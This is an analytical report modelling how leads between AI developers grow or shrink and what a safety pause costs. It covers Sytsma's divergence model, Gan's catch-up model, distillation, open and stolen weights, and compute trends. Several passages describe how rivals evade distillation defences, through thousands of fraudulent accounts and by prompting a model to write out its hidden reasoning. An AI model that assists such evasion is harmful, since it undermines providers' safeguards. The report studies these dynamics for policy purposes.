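Using the figure of 0.5 a year as λ makes a small gap grow too slowly at first and too fast later. If D starts at 0.1, it reaches 0.16 after a year, whereas adding a steady 0.5 a year would take it to 0.6. After 20 years, the steady rate takes D to 10.1, but a λ of 0.5 takes it past 2,000, which implies that the ratio between the two blocs' technology is a number with more than 950 digits.

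Sytsma acknowledges that a follower might catch up faster as the gap widened, in which case the gap would approach a very large but finite size. One reason to expect this is that reproducing a capability tends to get cheaper once someone has demonstrated it, as he notes in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026). The model is therefore more useful for working out whether a gap grows than for predicting how large it gets.

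### What a positive λ means for a short pause

With λ at 0.5, the gap doubles about every 1.4 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.5). That is fast by the standards of economic history, but the doubling time is still much longer than a pause of a few weeks.

| λ per year | Effect on the gap | Change in two weeks | Change in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | doubles in 1.4 years | +1.9% | +4.3% |
| 0.12 | doubles in 5.8 years | +0.5% | +1.0% |
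| −0.14 | halves in 5 years | −0.5% | −1.2% |
| −0.30 | halves in 2.3 years | −1.1% | −2.5% |

For a leader that is six months ahead, the feedback adds only about eight days to its lead in a month, even at the upper bound. If the leader stops completely for that month, it gives up those eight days plus the ordinary month of progress that its rival makes in the meantime, which is by far the larger part of the loss.

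The feedback part grows, as the argument about pausing implies. If the lead expands at this rate for a year, it will reach almost ten months, and a developer that pauses for a month will lose about 13 days of feedback instead of eight. So a developer that expects λ to be 0.5 has some reason to pause now rather than next year, but hardly any reason to pause this month rather than next month.

The lasting effect of a pause also depends on λ. If λ is positive, a leader that gave up a tenth of its lead would still have a tenth less years later than if it had not paused, and that tenth would be larger in absolute terms because the lead would have grown. If the pause used up the whole lead and D became negative, the feedback would widen the rival's lead instead. If λ is negative, the loss would shrink along with the rest of the gap.

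### Two routes to divergence without self-improvement

In Sytsma's model, the gap can grow even if λ is negative. Let a be the rate at which diffusion closes the technology gap (so λ = −a), and let b be the rate at which the follower closes the deployment gap.

The first route is what Sytsma calls a development flywheel, in which better technology leads to wider use and wider use leads to better technology. If each unit of D adds ρ a year to the deployment gap, deployment settles where ρ × D = b × Z, so Z is ρ × D ÷ b. Learning from that deployment adds β × ρ × D ÷ b to the technology gap, while diffusion removes a × D. The gap grows if

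β × ρ > a × b.

This assumes that there is enough hardware to run all the AI that the leader wants to use. If there isn't, wider deployment has to wait for more chips and data centres, and the second route takes over: the leader earns more, spends part of the extra income on hardware, runs more AI and learns from it. Let c be the rate at which the follower closes the hardware gap and μ be how strongly a gap in income feeds into a gap in hardware. If investment responds quickly to income, the condition for growth becomes

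β × μ > a × (c − μ).

In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, a, b and c are all 0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware the gap would grow, because 0.08 is greater than 0.0225. With scarce hardware it shrinks, because 0.010 is less than 0.015. But if μ rises to 0.07, the two sides of the inequality become 0.014 and 0.012 and the gap grows despite the shortage, so a chip shortage can help the follower at first and the leader later.

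A pause in release would weaken these two routes, and a pause in internal use would weaken the self-improvement in λ. Sytsma simulates neither pause, since he tests only interventions by the follower.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma drew 4,000 random sets of parameters and simulated 20 years with each. The leader's outside advantage lasted between 3 and 24 months before fading. He counted an outcome as extreme if the leader's income per person grew to at least 100 times the follower's.

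The two blocs converged in roughly 20% of the runs. About half of the runs reached the 100-fold gap, with the share ranging from 39% to 62% depending on how long the head start lasted and how quickly investment responded. In the rest, the blocs diverged slowly, and the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher after 20 years. A longer head start hardly changed whether the blocs diverged, but it made extreme outcomes more common.

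A positive λ was present in 96% of the extreme outcomes. Another 80 runs reached them by reinvesting in hardware, and two by the flywheel. In a blog post also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median time of about 10 years with a positive λ and 14.5 years without one.

He then let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. The stronger of two policy packages restricted the leader's chips, infrastructure and frontier research. At its highest intensity, it prevented 93% of the extreme outcomes in runs with a negative λ, but only 12% in runs with a positive λ. Acting much earlier raised the 12% to about 25%.

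### How the range of λ shaped the results

These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew λ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made 62.5% of the draws positive. In his model, every run with a positive λ diverges whatever the other parameters are, so at most 37.5% of the runs could have converged.

We can use his counts to estimate the outcomes for a different mix of positive and negative λ. About 2,500 draws should have had a positive λ, and 1,942 of those runs (78%) ended in an extreme outcome. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 (5%) did. A little over half of the runs with a negative λ converged. The table keeps these rates fixed and changes only how often λ is positive.

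| Draws with a positive λ | Runs that converge | Runs with an extreme outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 21% | 51% |
| 50% | 28% | 42% |
| 20% | 45% | 20% |
| None | 56% | 5% |

So someone who thinks a positive λ is unlikely should also expect extreme outcomes to be uncommon. The simulations can't show how likely a positive λ is, because the value of λ is one of their assumptions.

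The finding that late intervention rarely helps has a similar weakness. Even the strongest package lowered λ by only 0.06, while λ averaged 0.25 in the draws where it was positive. That cut makes λ negative in 12% of those draws. Sytsma showed that weak measures against self-improvement rarely work, but he didn't test a policy that would greatly slow it or speed up diffusion.

### A model with much faster catch-up

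The lower end of the range may matter even more. At −0.30, the fastest diffusion Sytsma allows, a follower needs more than two years to close half of the gap. In Gan's model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), diffusion alone closes 10.6% of the capability gap each month, which corresponds to a λ of about −1.3 a year and halves the gap in six and a half months. If Sytsma had extended his range that far, only 28% of the draws would have been positive.

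In a simple version of Gan's model, the leader advances at speed v_L, the follower's own research advances at speed v_F, and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap G each month:

dG/dt = v_L − v_F − δ × G.

The gap settles at (v_L − v_F) ÷ δ. At that point the follower is moving as fast as the leader, thanks to what it copies, so dividing by v_L gives the lead in months:

(1 − v_F ÷ v_L) ÷ δ.

Suppose the leader advances by three points a month, the follower's own research adds one, and δ is 10%.

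| Case | Resting gap | Lead in months | Time to catch a leader that halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 20 points | 6.7 | 11 months |
| Both research speeds double | 40 points | 6.7 | 11 months |
| Only the leader's speed doubles | 50 points | 8.3 | 18 months |

When only the leader speeds up, its lead in months grows but cannot exceed 1 ÷ δ, or ten months, no matter how fast the leader becomes. Automation could raise that limit only by slowing diffusion.

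The times in the last column are longer than the lead because diffusion weakens as the follower gets closer and has less left to copy. If the leader slows down without stopping, it keeps some lead as long as it progresses faster than the follower would through its own research alone.

Gan chose his diffusion rate of 10.6% to fit a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so it isn't a measurement either. If diffusion is that fast, λ will be negative unless the feedback loop is extremely strong. With software efficiency doubling every six months, the product of the three terms would have to exceed about 1.9. At Sytsma's diffusion rate of 0.14 a year, 1.1 would be enough.

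### Economic blocs and companies

Sytsma models blocs over 20 years, and his first results after the start are at three months, which is longer than most pauses a company might consider. He measures income, which depends on factories, investment and the whole workforce as well as on AI. He also leaves out third parties, so a leader that stops in his model can lose ground only to one follower.

Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. In an appendix he relaxes this assumption and finds that deployment may then add either more or less to the income gap, depending on how much AI each bloc already uses. The assumption matters mainly for the deployment and hardware routes. It doesn't affect λ, which concerns how technology improves, or the 1.4-year doubling time that follows from λ. But he assumes too that the AI works reliably and stays under control, which removes the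 main reason to pause.

λ could be higher or lower for a company than for a bloc. Rival companies in the same country can hire each other's staff and buy chips from the same suppliers, which should make catching up easier. But Forethought expects a company to be better coordinated than a country and to have less trouble with diffusion. A LessWrong comment on *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI did the research and no people held the important secrets. If so, automation would raise λ in two ways, by strengthening the leader's feedback loop and by weakening the diffusion that opposes it.

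## Estimating how fast rivals catch up

Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the estimates of how well labour can replace chips, doubts that self-improvement would protect a lead. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A follower with access to GPT-8 could then use it to train GPT-9 and move ahead without having paid for GPT-7 or GPT-8. If he is right, a leader that paused at GPT-8 could be overtaken by any rival with access to that model.

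The strength of the objection depends on what kind of access the follower has to GPT-8. It might pay to use GPT-8 as a research assistant, train its own model on GPT-8's answers, or obtain the weights (the trained numbers that make up the model). Only the weights would give it the same model that OpenAI has.

The Chinese developer MiniMax has used Anthropic's Claude Code to write, analyse and refine its software, according to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). But followers haven't been able to skip the research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that MiniMax and another Chinese company, Zhipu AI, still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. They would have little reason to do that if they could start from the leader's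 latest model.

### What a leader can withhold

The most direct reply to Whitfill is that OpenAI doesn't have to sell GPT-8. It could use the model internally and sell a weaker one, or one that is very capable only at a narrow job. Automation makes keeping the best model private more valuable. If AI makes the leader's research four times as fast, four months of private use bring as much progress as sixteen months of work without AI. But the leader gives up customer data and the revenue its best model would have earned, which could have bought more chips.

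OpenAI could also sell GPT-8 but ration it, which would hinder a rival that wanted to rent thousands of AI researchers. But training on a model's answers, called distillation, requires much less use, and a rival can spread that use over many accounts. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* repeats Anthropic's allegation that operators linked to Alibaba had more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June 2026, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which is no more than a busy ordinary customer might have, so a limit low enough to stop it would hurt paying customers too.

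Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers, which makes such patterns hard to find. The three agencies advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, but honest customers suspected by mistake would then get worse answers.

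Many US developers also hide their models' reasoning traces, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small open-weight model on the output of three commercial models and tested it on two sets of mathematics problems. After training on questions and answers alone, it solved 3% of the easier set, GSM8K, and 11% of the harder set, MATH. After training on reasoning traces, it solved 52% to 55% of GSM8K and 12% to 16% of MATH. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, but less than full traces.

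Hiding the traces therefore made a very large difference on one test and little difference on the other. Some of the larger gain may come simply from the follower's model learning to write out its working, which the follower could teach it without using a rival's model. Followers can also get around the restriction, as DeepSeek did by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it down step by step. Hiding the traces also makes it harder for the leader's honest customers to check how the model reached its answers.

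### Training on a rival's answers

The technical meaning of "distillation" is narrower than the everyday one. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the term originally meant training a model to match the probabilities another model assigns to each possible output. Rivals usually see only the other model's finished text, so they use it as synthetic training data.

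CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes how a follower can also use the leader's model to remove errors from its existing data, or to grade its own model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading becomes more valuable as tasks get harder. A simple program can check a sum, but only a very capable model can judge whether someone has correctly converted a whole codebase to another programming language. This work runs on the leader's hardware, which leaves the follower's chips free for other things.

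In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that these contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. If Epoch AI's figure of 6.4 billion tokens is right, even a third of that would be about 8 to 21 times the data DeepSeek used to fine-tune its R1 model. CNAS puts the difference higher, at orders of magnitude.

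An equal division is also misleading because MiniMax accounted for 13 million exchanges and DeepSeek for only 150,000. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, they contained at most 3.6 billion tokens, fewer than R1's fine-tuning data contained. Claude's answers may therefore have mattered a great deal to MiniMax and little to DeepSeek, though DeepSeek may also have used other companies' models.

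Followers react quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Most of the delay comes afterwards, while the follower trains its own model. Epoch AI suggests that a training run typically takes three months, and the leader moves further ahead during that time.

Sources disagree about how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. The US agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found the practice widespread, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. In *Distillation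 Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) similarly thinks that answers from frontier models help a developer get started on reasoning, but that Chinese progress wouldn't slow massively without them.

The agencies don't publish their evidence, and they make at least one mistake with dates. They list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. Anthropic uses its findings to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported.

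Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows why the causes are hard to separate. It scored 158 on the ECI, five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The agencies say Moonshot trained it partly on data from Fable 5, and the White House says Moonshot also trained it on advanced Nvidia chips through cloud services in Thailand. Measuring the effect of distillation properly would require training the same model with and without the copied data, which CNAS expects would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

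The available estimates are rough but reasonably consistent. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, which isn't enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage. IFP links a tenfold American advantage in compute to a lead of about eight months. If "several-fold" means three to five times, that ratio implies that distillation saves a follower roughly four to five and a half months. IFP also cites a US industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months to the American lead. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* gives a possible lead of 12 to 24 months if the US stopped both distillation and evasion of the chip controls. Seven months is probably near the upper end for distillation alone, since the companies that supplied the estimate want protection from it.

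The saving would also shrink as followers found substitutes. CNAS sees the small size of China's expert training data industry as a sign that Chinese developers depend on American models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that this industry would grow if there were demand, and that losing the ability to distill would be a temporary setback. Independent laboratories would suffer most, because companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of data from their own products.

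### Ideas and the people who carry them

A follower can also copy the method behind a result, and sometimes only needs to know that the result is possible. Within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, several laboratories had built reasoning models of their own, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

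But leaders can also copy ideas from followers. DeepSeek, for example, published efficient methods that the leaders were free to use. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying ideas helps followers much more than it helps leaders. Copying may still favor followers during a pause, because a leader that has stopped training can't immediately use what others publish.

Researchers who change employers take unpublished ideas with them. The leaders have an advantage over Chinese developers in this respect, since OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs. Pay is less of a barrier to moves between the leading US companies. A researcher who makes such a move can use a method immediately, because the new employer has enough chips to test it.

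### Open weights

Once one follower releases a model's weights, others can distil from that model without a US company being able to notice or stop them. A capability that Moonshot learned from Claude could reach a dozen other developers this way. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so developers don't need to use Claude or GPT.

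American developers do this too. Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently but began fine-tuning it on data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of access would generally have barred it from using their models this way.

The best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so open weights help distant followers more than a close rival. They also limit what a leader can achieve by withholding its latest model, because a follower a year behind can still learn from an open model four months behind.

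### Stolen weights

Of the forms of access, theft best fits Whitfill's objection. A thief with GPT-8's weights could run it without restrictions and read its reasoning. IFP writes that well-resourced, state-backed attackers can steal weights today and that AI companies can't stop them. IFP expects that if a US company trained a model that could do all of the company's research, foreign governments would make stealing it a priority.

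A Chinese developer that stole the leader's model would still need chips to run it. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, it could run only about a tenth as many AI researchers. If ten times as many researchers make progress about three times as fast, as in the Jones model with λ at 0.5, the developer would catch up immediately but then progress at about a third of the leader's pace and fall behind again. If the leader had paused, the developer would pull ahead instead.

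Better security is expensive, but a frontier company can afford it. IFP cites RAND's estimate that a secure data centre for running models would cost $277 million to $345 million at full scale, while the largest new AI data centres cost tens of billions.

### The falling cost of repeating a result

Even a follower that steals nothing benefits, because the compute needed to reach a known level of capability falls over time. How fast it falls is disputed. An older study of pretraining by Ho and colleagues found that it fell by a factor of three each year between 2012 and 2023.

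A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025) that this rate understates how fast developers can catch up. For each of several levels on a benchmark index, the researcher identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with less training compute than any before them, then fitted a line through those models to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The median line showed it falling by a factor of 16 per year, and a weighted average gave a factor of about 60. The researcher forecast a factor of 20 for the next year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

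The lines vary widely, with one implying a fall by a factor of 2 a year and another by a factor of almost 30,000. A critic in the comments argued that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The critic withdrew that claim after the researcher removed both models and the average fell only to 44, while the median stayed at 16. The critic still thought the method was unreliable, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, but agreed that a factor of 3 a year was too low and predicted a fall by a factor of about 13 for one level over the following year.

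Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews estimates for pretraining alone that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their uncertainty. Its best guess for all kinds of training is 10-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. Whitfill has criticised an earlier paper by the same author for assuming that every laboratory's methods are equally good, and thinks the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than that paper's estimate.

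The next table uses these rates to estimate how long a follower limited to a tenth of the leader's training compute would take to catch up, assuming that the compute requirement falls steadily.

| Fall in compute needed per year | Basis | Time until a tenth is enough | Fall in one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, pretraining only | 25 months | 9% |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 12 months | 17% |
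| 16 times | MIRI researcher's median | 10 months | 21% |
| 20 times | MIRI researcher's forecast | 9 months | 22% |
| 60 times | MIRI researcher's weighted average | 7 months | 29% |

Chinese models are about six to eight months behind the leading models, despite having roughly a tenth of the total computing power. An eight-month lag would imply that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 32-fold a year, which supports the higher estimates. But the compute gap between individual training runs may be smaller than the gap in total computing power, in which case a slower fall would produce the same lag. A 10- to 20-fold fall each year seems a sensible working figure.

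### What automation changes

If the leader automates its research and keeps its best models internal, some of these channels should become weaker and others stronger.

| Channel | Likely change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the leader's answers | weaker | Rivals can use only the models on sale, which fall further behind the internal ones |
| Published ideas | weaker | The leader has more reason to keep results secret, though a release still shows what is possible |
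| Staff who move | weaker | Fewer people know how the newest methods work |
| Open weights | uncertain | Followers can share what they have, but the leader's newest advances reach them later |
| Theft of weights | stronger | Whoever runs the stolen model also gets its ability to do research |
| Cheaper repetition of known results | stronger | Followers have AI researchers too, and can use them to reconstruct a method |

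The overall effect depends mainly on security. If the weights stay secret, diffusion should slow, and λ in Sytsma's model would rise. Epoch AI expects that developers with more chips will be able to run more copies of the best AI researchers, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same. But even a single leak of the weights could, within a day, erase a lead that took a year to build.

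Distillation may become rarer but more useful to rivals. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, points out that copying today's capabilities also gives a follower a better starting point for building tomorrow's. So even a weakened version of the leader's model could speed up a rival's research if it were good enough to help.

### How a pause affects different rivals

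A leader that pauses stops producing new work for rivals to copy. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned in 2024 that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. A rival that depended on the leader in this way would slow down after a pause began, but not immediately, because it would still be learning from what the leader had already released.

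In the earlier example based on Gan's model, a follower 20 points behind the leader gains three points a month, two from copying and one from its own research. The table compares its gains while the leader halts completely with those of a rival that gains three points a month from its own automated research alone.

| Points gained while the leader halts | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
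| Follower that can still copy | 2.9 | 7.8 | 13.5 |
| The same follower, unable to copy | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Rival with its own automated research | 3 | 9 | 18 |

The follower that copies slows by only 5% in the first month and by a quarter over six months. A leader that hopes its rivals will slow down with it would therefore have to pause for much longer than a few weeks.

It matters more whether followers can keep copying during the pause. If the leader stops training but continues to sell its latest model, followers lose nothing they already had. If it withholds a new model and continues its research, they have less to copy while the leader still advances. But the middle row exaggerates how much a leader could achieve by cutting off access, because followers would still have open weights, published ideas and the answers they had already collected. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American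 chips* argues that China could not keep up without American help, but much of that help is chips, which a developer's pause would not take away.

The nearest rivals belong in the bottom row. The leading US companies are only weeks or months apart, train on their own frontier models and have enough chips to test their own ideas, so a pause by one would barely slow the others. More followers will join that row as they automate their research. MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. If such systems become good enough to replace what followers now copy, a pause after automation will slow fewer rivals than a pause today.

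## Calculating what a month of pausing costs

Suppose that a leading developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival, and that the rival keeps working while the leader pauses. Suppose also that effective compute grows tenfold a year for both, or about 0.192 log units a month (ln 10 ÷ 12). This growth rate is probably low. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of 4 to 5 times a year in training compute and estimates of 3 to 10 times a year for algorithmic efficiency, which together make effective compute grow 12- to 50-fold a year.

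### Two equally automated developers

If AI speeds up both developers' research by the same factor, the leader is still four months ahead, but those months contain more progress. At ten times normal speed, they contain as much progress as 40 months at normal speed. The table gives the leader's capability share (its part of the two developers' combined capability) after complete halts of different lengths.

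| Length of the halt | Normal speed | Triple speed | Ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 91% | 99.95% |
| 1 month | 64% | 85% | 99.7% |
| 2 months | 59% | 76% | 98% |
| 3 months | 55% | 64% | 87% |
| 4 months | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 months | 45% | 36% | 13% |

A one-month pause lowers the leader's share by about 4 percentage points at normal research speed, 6 at triple speed and only a quarter of a point at ten times normal speed. The loss peaks at 6.4 points when research runs about 2.3 times as fast as normal, then falls as the leader gets further ahead. The log gap, by contrast, shrinks in proportion to research speed, by 0.19 at normal speed, 0.58 at triple speed and 1.92 at ten times normal speed.

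The best estimate of Anthropic's research speed-up in October 2026 was about 1.7, well short of triple speed. According to Kahn (2026), OpenAI's agents produce over three days' worth of research for each day its staff work, but that is a measure of output rather than progress. If both developers in the example had a speed-up of 1.7, a one-month halt would reduce the leader's share from 79% to 73%. That is almost the largest loss a one-month halt can cause with a four-month lead, so further automation wouldn't increase that loss much.

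### When the pause outlasts the lead

All three columns reach 50% at four months because the pause has by then used up the lead, so the developers are level at any speed. Automation concentrates the loss around that point. At normal speed, the leader loses 4 to 5 points in each month of the pause. At ten times the speed, it loses about 2 points over the first two months combined, but 37 points in each of the fourth and fifth months.

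A highly automated leader loses very little share if its pause ends well before the rival catches up, but it can lose nearly all of it if the pause runs slightly too long. The leader would need to know the size of its lead quite precisely, which is difficult when rivals keep their best models private.

Suppose the leader believes it is four months ahead, but the true figure is equally likely to be two months or six. At normal speed this uncertainty makes almost no difference, and the average loss from a one-month halt is still about 4 points. At ten times the speed, a leader that knew it was four months ahead would lose only a quarter of a point, but the uncertainty raises the average loss to more than 5 points, because a leader that was only two months ahead would fall from 98% to 87%.

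The rival may also need more or less than four months to catch up. If it has been making part of its progress by copying, it slows down as it gets closer to a leader that has halted. Gan derives the ratio of the catch-up time to the lead,

(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u,

where u is the rival's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader halts. The formula assumes that the rival was keeping pace with the leader before the halt, that its own research runs at a constant speed, and that it copies a fixed share of the remaining gap each month.

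| Share of the rival's progress that comes from copying | Time to catch a leader that is four months ahead |
|---|---|
| None | 4 months |
| 50% | 5.5 months |
| 80% | 8 months |
| 94% | 12 months |

The AI Futures Project judges that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its rival would take about a year to catch up if the leader halted. If the lead is only four months, both estimates can be right only if the rival copies nearly everything. That seems far more copying than happens among the leading US companies, which do their own frontier research, so a US leader should assume that its rivals would catch up if it paused for much longer than its lead.

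A rival with enough chips can catch up in less time than the length of the lead. In Gan's main scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. That follower is faster because it has twice as many chips as the leader had at the same level six months earlier, and it can also copy the leader.

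A leader that loses first place can regain it. Gan also considers a leader that halts for three years while its follower continues. The follower passes it, but then has nobody left to copy and advances at only about 13% of the pace the leader would have at the same level and date. Less than four months after resuming, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This result assumes that the leader's computing power doubles every six months throughout the halt, which investors might not finance. A rival that didn't depend on copying would also be much harder to overtake.

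### When only the leader has automated its research

Now suppose that the leader's research runs at triple speed for six months while the rival's stays at normal speed. In that time the leader makes as much progress as the rival would make in 18 months, and the rival advances by six. The lead grows from 4 months to

4 + 18 − 6 = 16 months,

measured by how long the rival would take to cover the distance. If the leader then halts for a month, the rival gains one month, which is one sixteenth of the lead. The same halt before automation would have given back a quarter.

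The leader gives up more progress than before. Without the halt, its lead would have grown from 16 months to 18, but instead it fell to 15. A developer that only wants to stay ahead is still far safer than it was with a lead of four months.

Copying is one of two things that could make a pause less safe. Suppose the rival closes 10% of the gap each month by copying, and that copying provided 40% of its progress before the leader automated its research. After six months at triple speed, the leader would be 13 months ahead instead of 16. A one-month halt would then shrink its lead by 1.8 months, compared with slightly less than one month before automation, because a wider gap leaves the rival more to copy.

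The rival may also automate its research. If it reaches triple speed just as the leader pauses, it can cover the 16 months of progress in a little over five months. All figures in the table are in months of the rival's progress at normal speed.

| Situation | Lead | Ground lost in a one-month halt | Part of the lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Only the leader automated, no copying | 16 | 1 | 6% |
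| Only the leader automated, with copying | 13 | 1.8 | 14% |
| The rival reaches triple speed as the halt begins | 16 | 3 | 19% |

Even in the bottom row, the halt takes a smaller share of the lead than it would have before automation. But this depends on the leader getting six months of faster research before its rival automates. If the rival automates only a month after the leader, the lead will have grown to just six months of research at normal speed, and a one-month halt will take half of it.

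### Early and late pauses

In the simplest model of accelerating progress, pausing early is no better than pausing later, even though earlier months bring less progress.

Let x be the logarithm of a developer's capability, and suppose that its speed depends only on the level it has reached:

dx/dt = f(x).

A small step dx takes a time of dx ÷ f(x). The time needed to get from level x₁ to level x₂ is the sum of these steps,

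∫ dx ÷ f(x), taken from x₁ to x₂.

This sum doesn't depend on the calendar date. If the developer pauses for m months anywhere between the two levels, it resumes at the same level and speed, so it reaches the second level exactly m months late. At any date t after the pause, its capability is x(t − m), the level it would have reached m months earlier without the pause. If the rival's progress doesn't depend on the leader's, the gap between them at a fixed later date is the same whether the pause came early or late.

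In the earlier example of self-sustaining acceleration, a developer's first five doublings of efficiency take almost 17 months. A one-month halt extends this to almost 18, whether it comes in month 2 or month 16. A developer that stops in month 2 reaches every later stage a month late. When developers that didn't pause finish the five doublings, it still lacks the last and fastest month of progress, even though progress was slow when it stopped.

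The result holds only for dates after both pauses. In month 10, for example, a developer that paused in month 2 is behind, but one that plans to pause in month 16 is not.

Growing stocks of chips break the result, because a developer's speed then depends on the date as well as on its level:

dx/dt = c(t) × f(x),

where c(t) is the contribution of its chips. A halt wastes the computing time available during that month, and a later month contains more of it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a model of this kind. Computing power doubles every six months, research speed rises with the square root of research compute, and development takes 18 months to go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. With those assumptions, a one-month halt has these effects:

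| Start of the one-month halt | Delay in reaching the final level |
|---|---|
| Month 0 | 11 days |
| Month 9 | 18 days |
| Month 17 | 29 days |

A developer that pauses early resumes with more chips than it would originally have had at the same level, so it gradually makes up part of the delay. In the same model, a developer that starts a full year late can follow its original schedule while devoting an eighth of its computing power to research instead of half.

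This makes early pauses less damaging, but only for a developer that can tolerate being behind for a while. Immediately after an early one-month pause, the developer is a full month late, and a rival could overtake it before the extra chips have made up the lost time. For this reason, Gan measures the delay at every level of capability instead of only at the end. The rival's stock of chips grows too. In Gan's work on agreements between countries, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 if both countries first pause for a year while their chips accumulate.

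Copying also favours an early pause. If the rival's copying reduces the lead by 10% each month, a pause that shrinks the lead also leaves the rival less to copy, so the pause's effect on the lead halves in about seven months. A month lost a year before the date that matters therefore reduces the lead on that date only about 30% as much as a month lost just before it.

An early pause could still cost more than a late one, but only if it is long enough for a rival to automate first and being first brings a lasting benefit. Suppose the leader is four months ahead. If it pauses for five months just before automating its research, the rival can automate first. If it takes the same pause six months after automating, it has already had several months as the only automated developer. In the simple model, the order in which they automate doesn't affect the gap between them at a later date. It would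 if, for example, the first developer could use its extra revenue to buy scarce chips, or could stop selling the models that others learn from.

For pauses much shorter than the developer's lead, chips and copying are therefore the main reasons to expect a late pause to cost more than an early one. Chips have this effect even without automation.

### Pausing only part of the work

Most real pauses stop only some of a developer's research. If a developer keeps working at a fraction q of its usual pace for m months, it ends up

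m × (1 − q)

months behind its original course. It has lost as much as it would have lost in a complete halt of that length. A month at three-quarters of the usual pace, for instance, costs about as much as a complete halt of a week. In the example at triple speed, that would lower the leader's share by 1.3 points instead of 6.

Estimating q is harder than applying the formula, because a company knows how much work it has stopped but not how much progress that work would have brought. Gan's square-root assumption gives a rough way to convert computing power into progress. The last column shows how long the leader in the example could continue the pause before a rival with equally fast research caught up. It ignores copying and growth in chips.

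| Research compute stopped | Remaining pace | Ground lost in a month | Time until a four-month lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 1.6 days | more than 6 years |
| 50% | 71% | 9 days | 14 months |
| 90% | 32% | 21 days | 6 months |
| 100% | 0% | 30 days | 4 months |

The first cuts slow research relatively little because the square root implies strongly diminishing returns to computing power. If research speed were proportional to compute, a developer that stopped using half its research compute would lose 15 days of progress a month instead of 9. The conversion also assumes that the developer cuts all its research evenly. It would lose more than the table shows if it stopped its most promising runs first, and less if it stopped its least promising ones.

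Restricting researchers to older models also delays a developer by less than the models' age suggests. In Gan's scenario, allowing only models from 21 months earlier would put the developer at most 12 months behind schedule.

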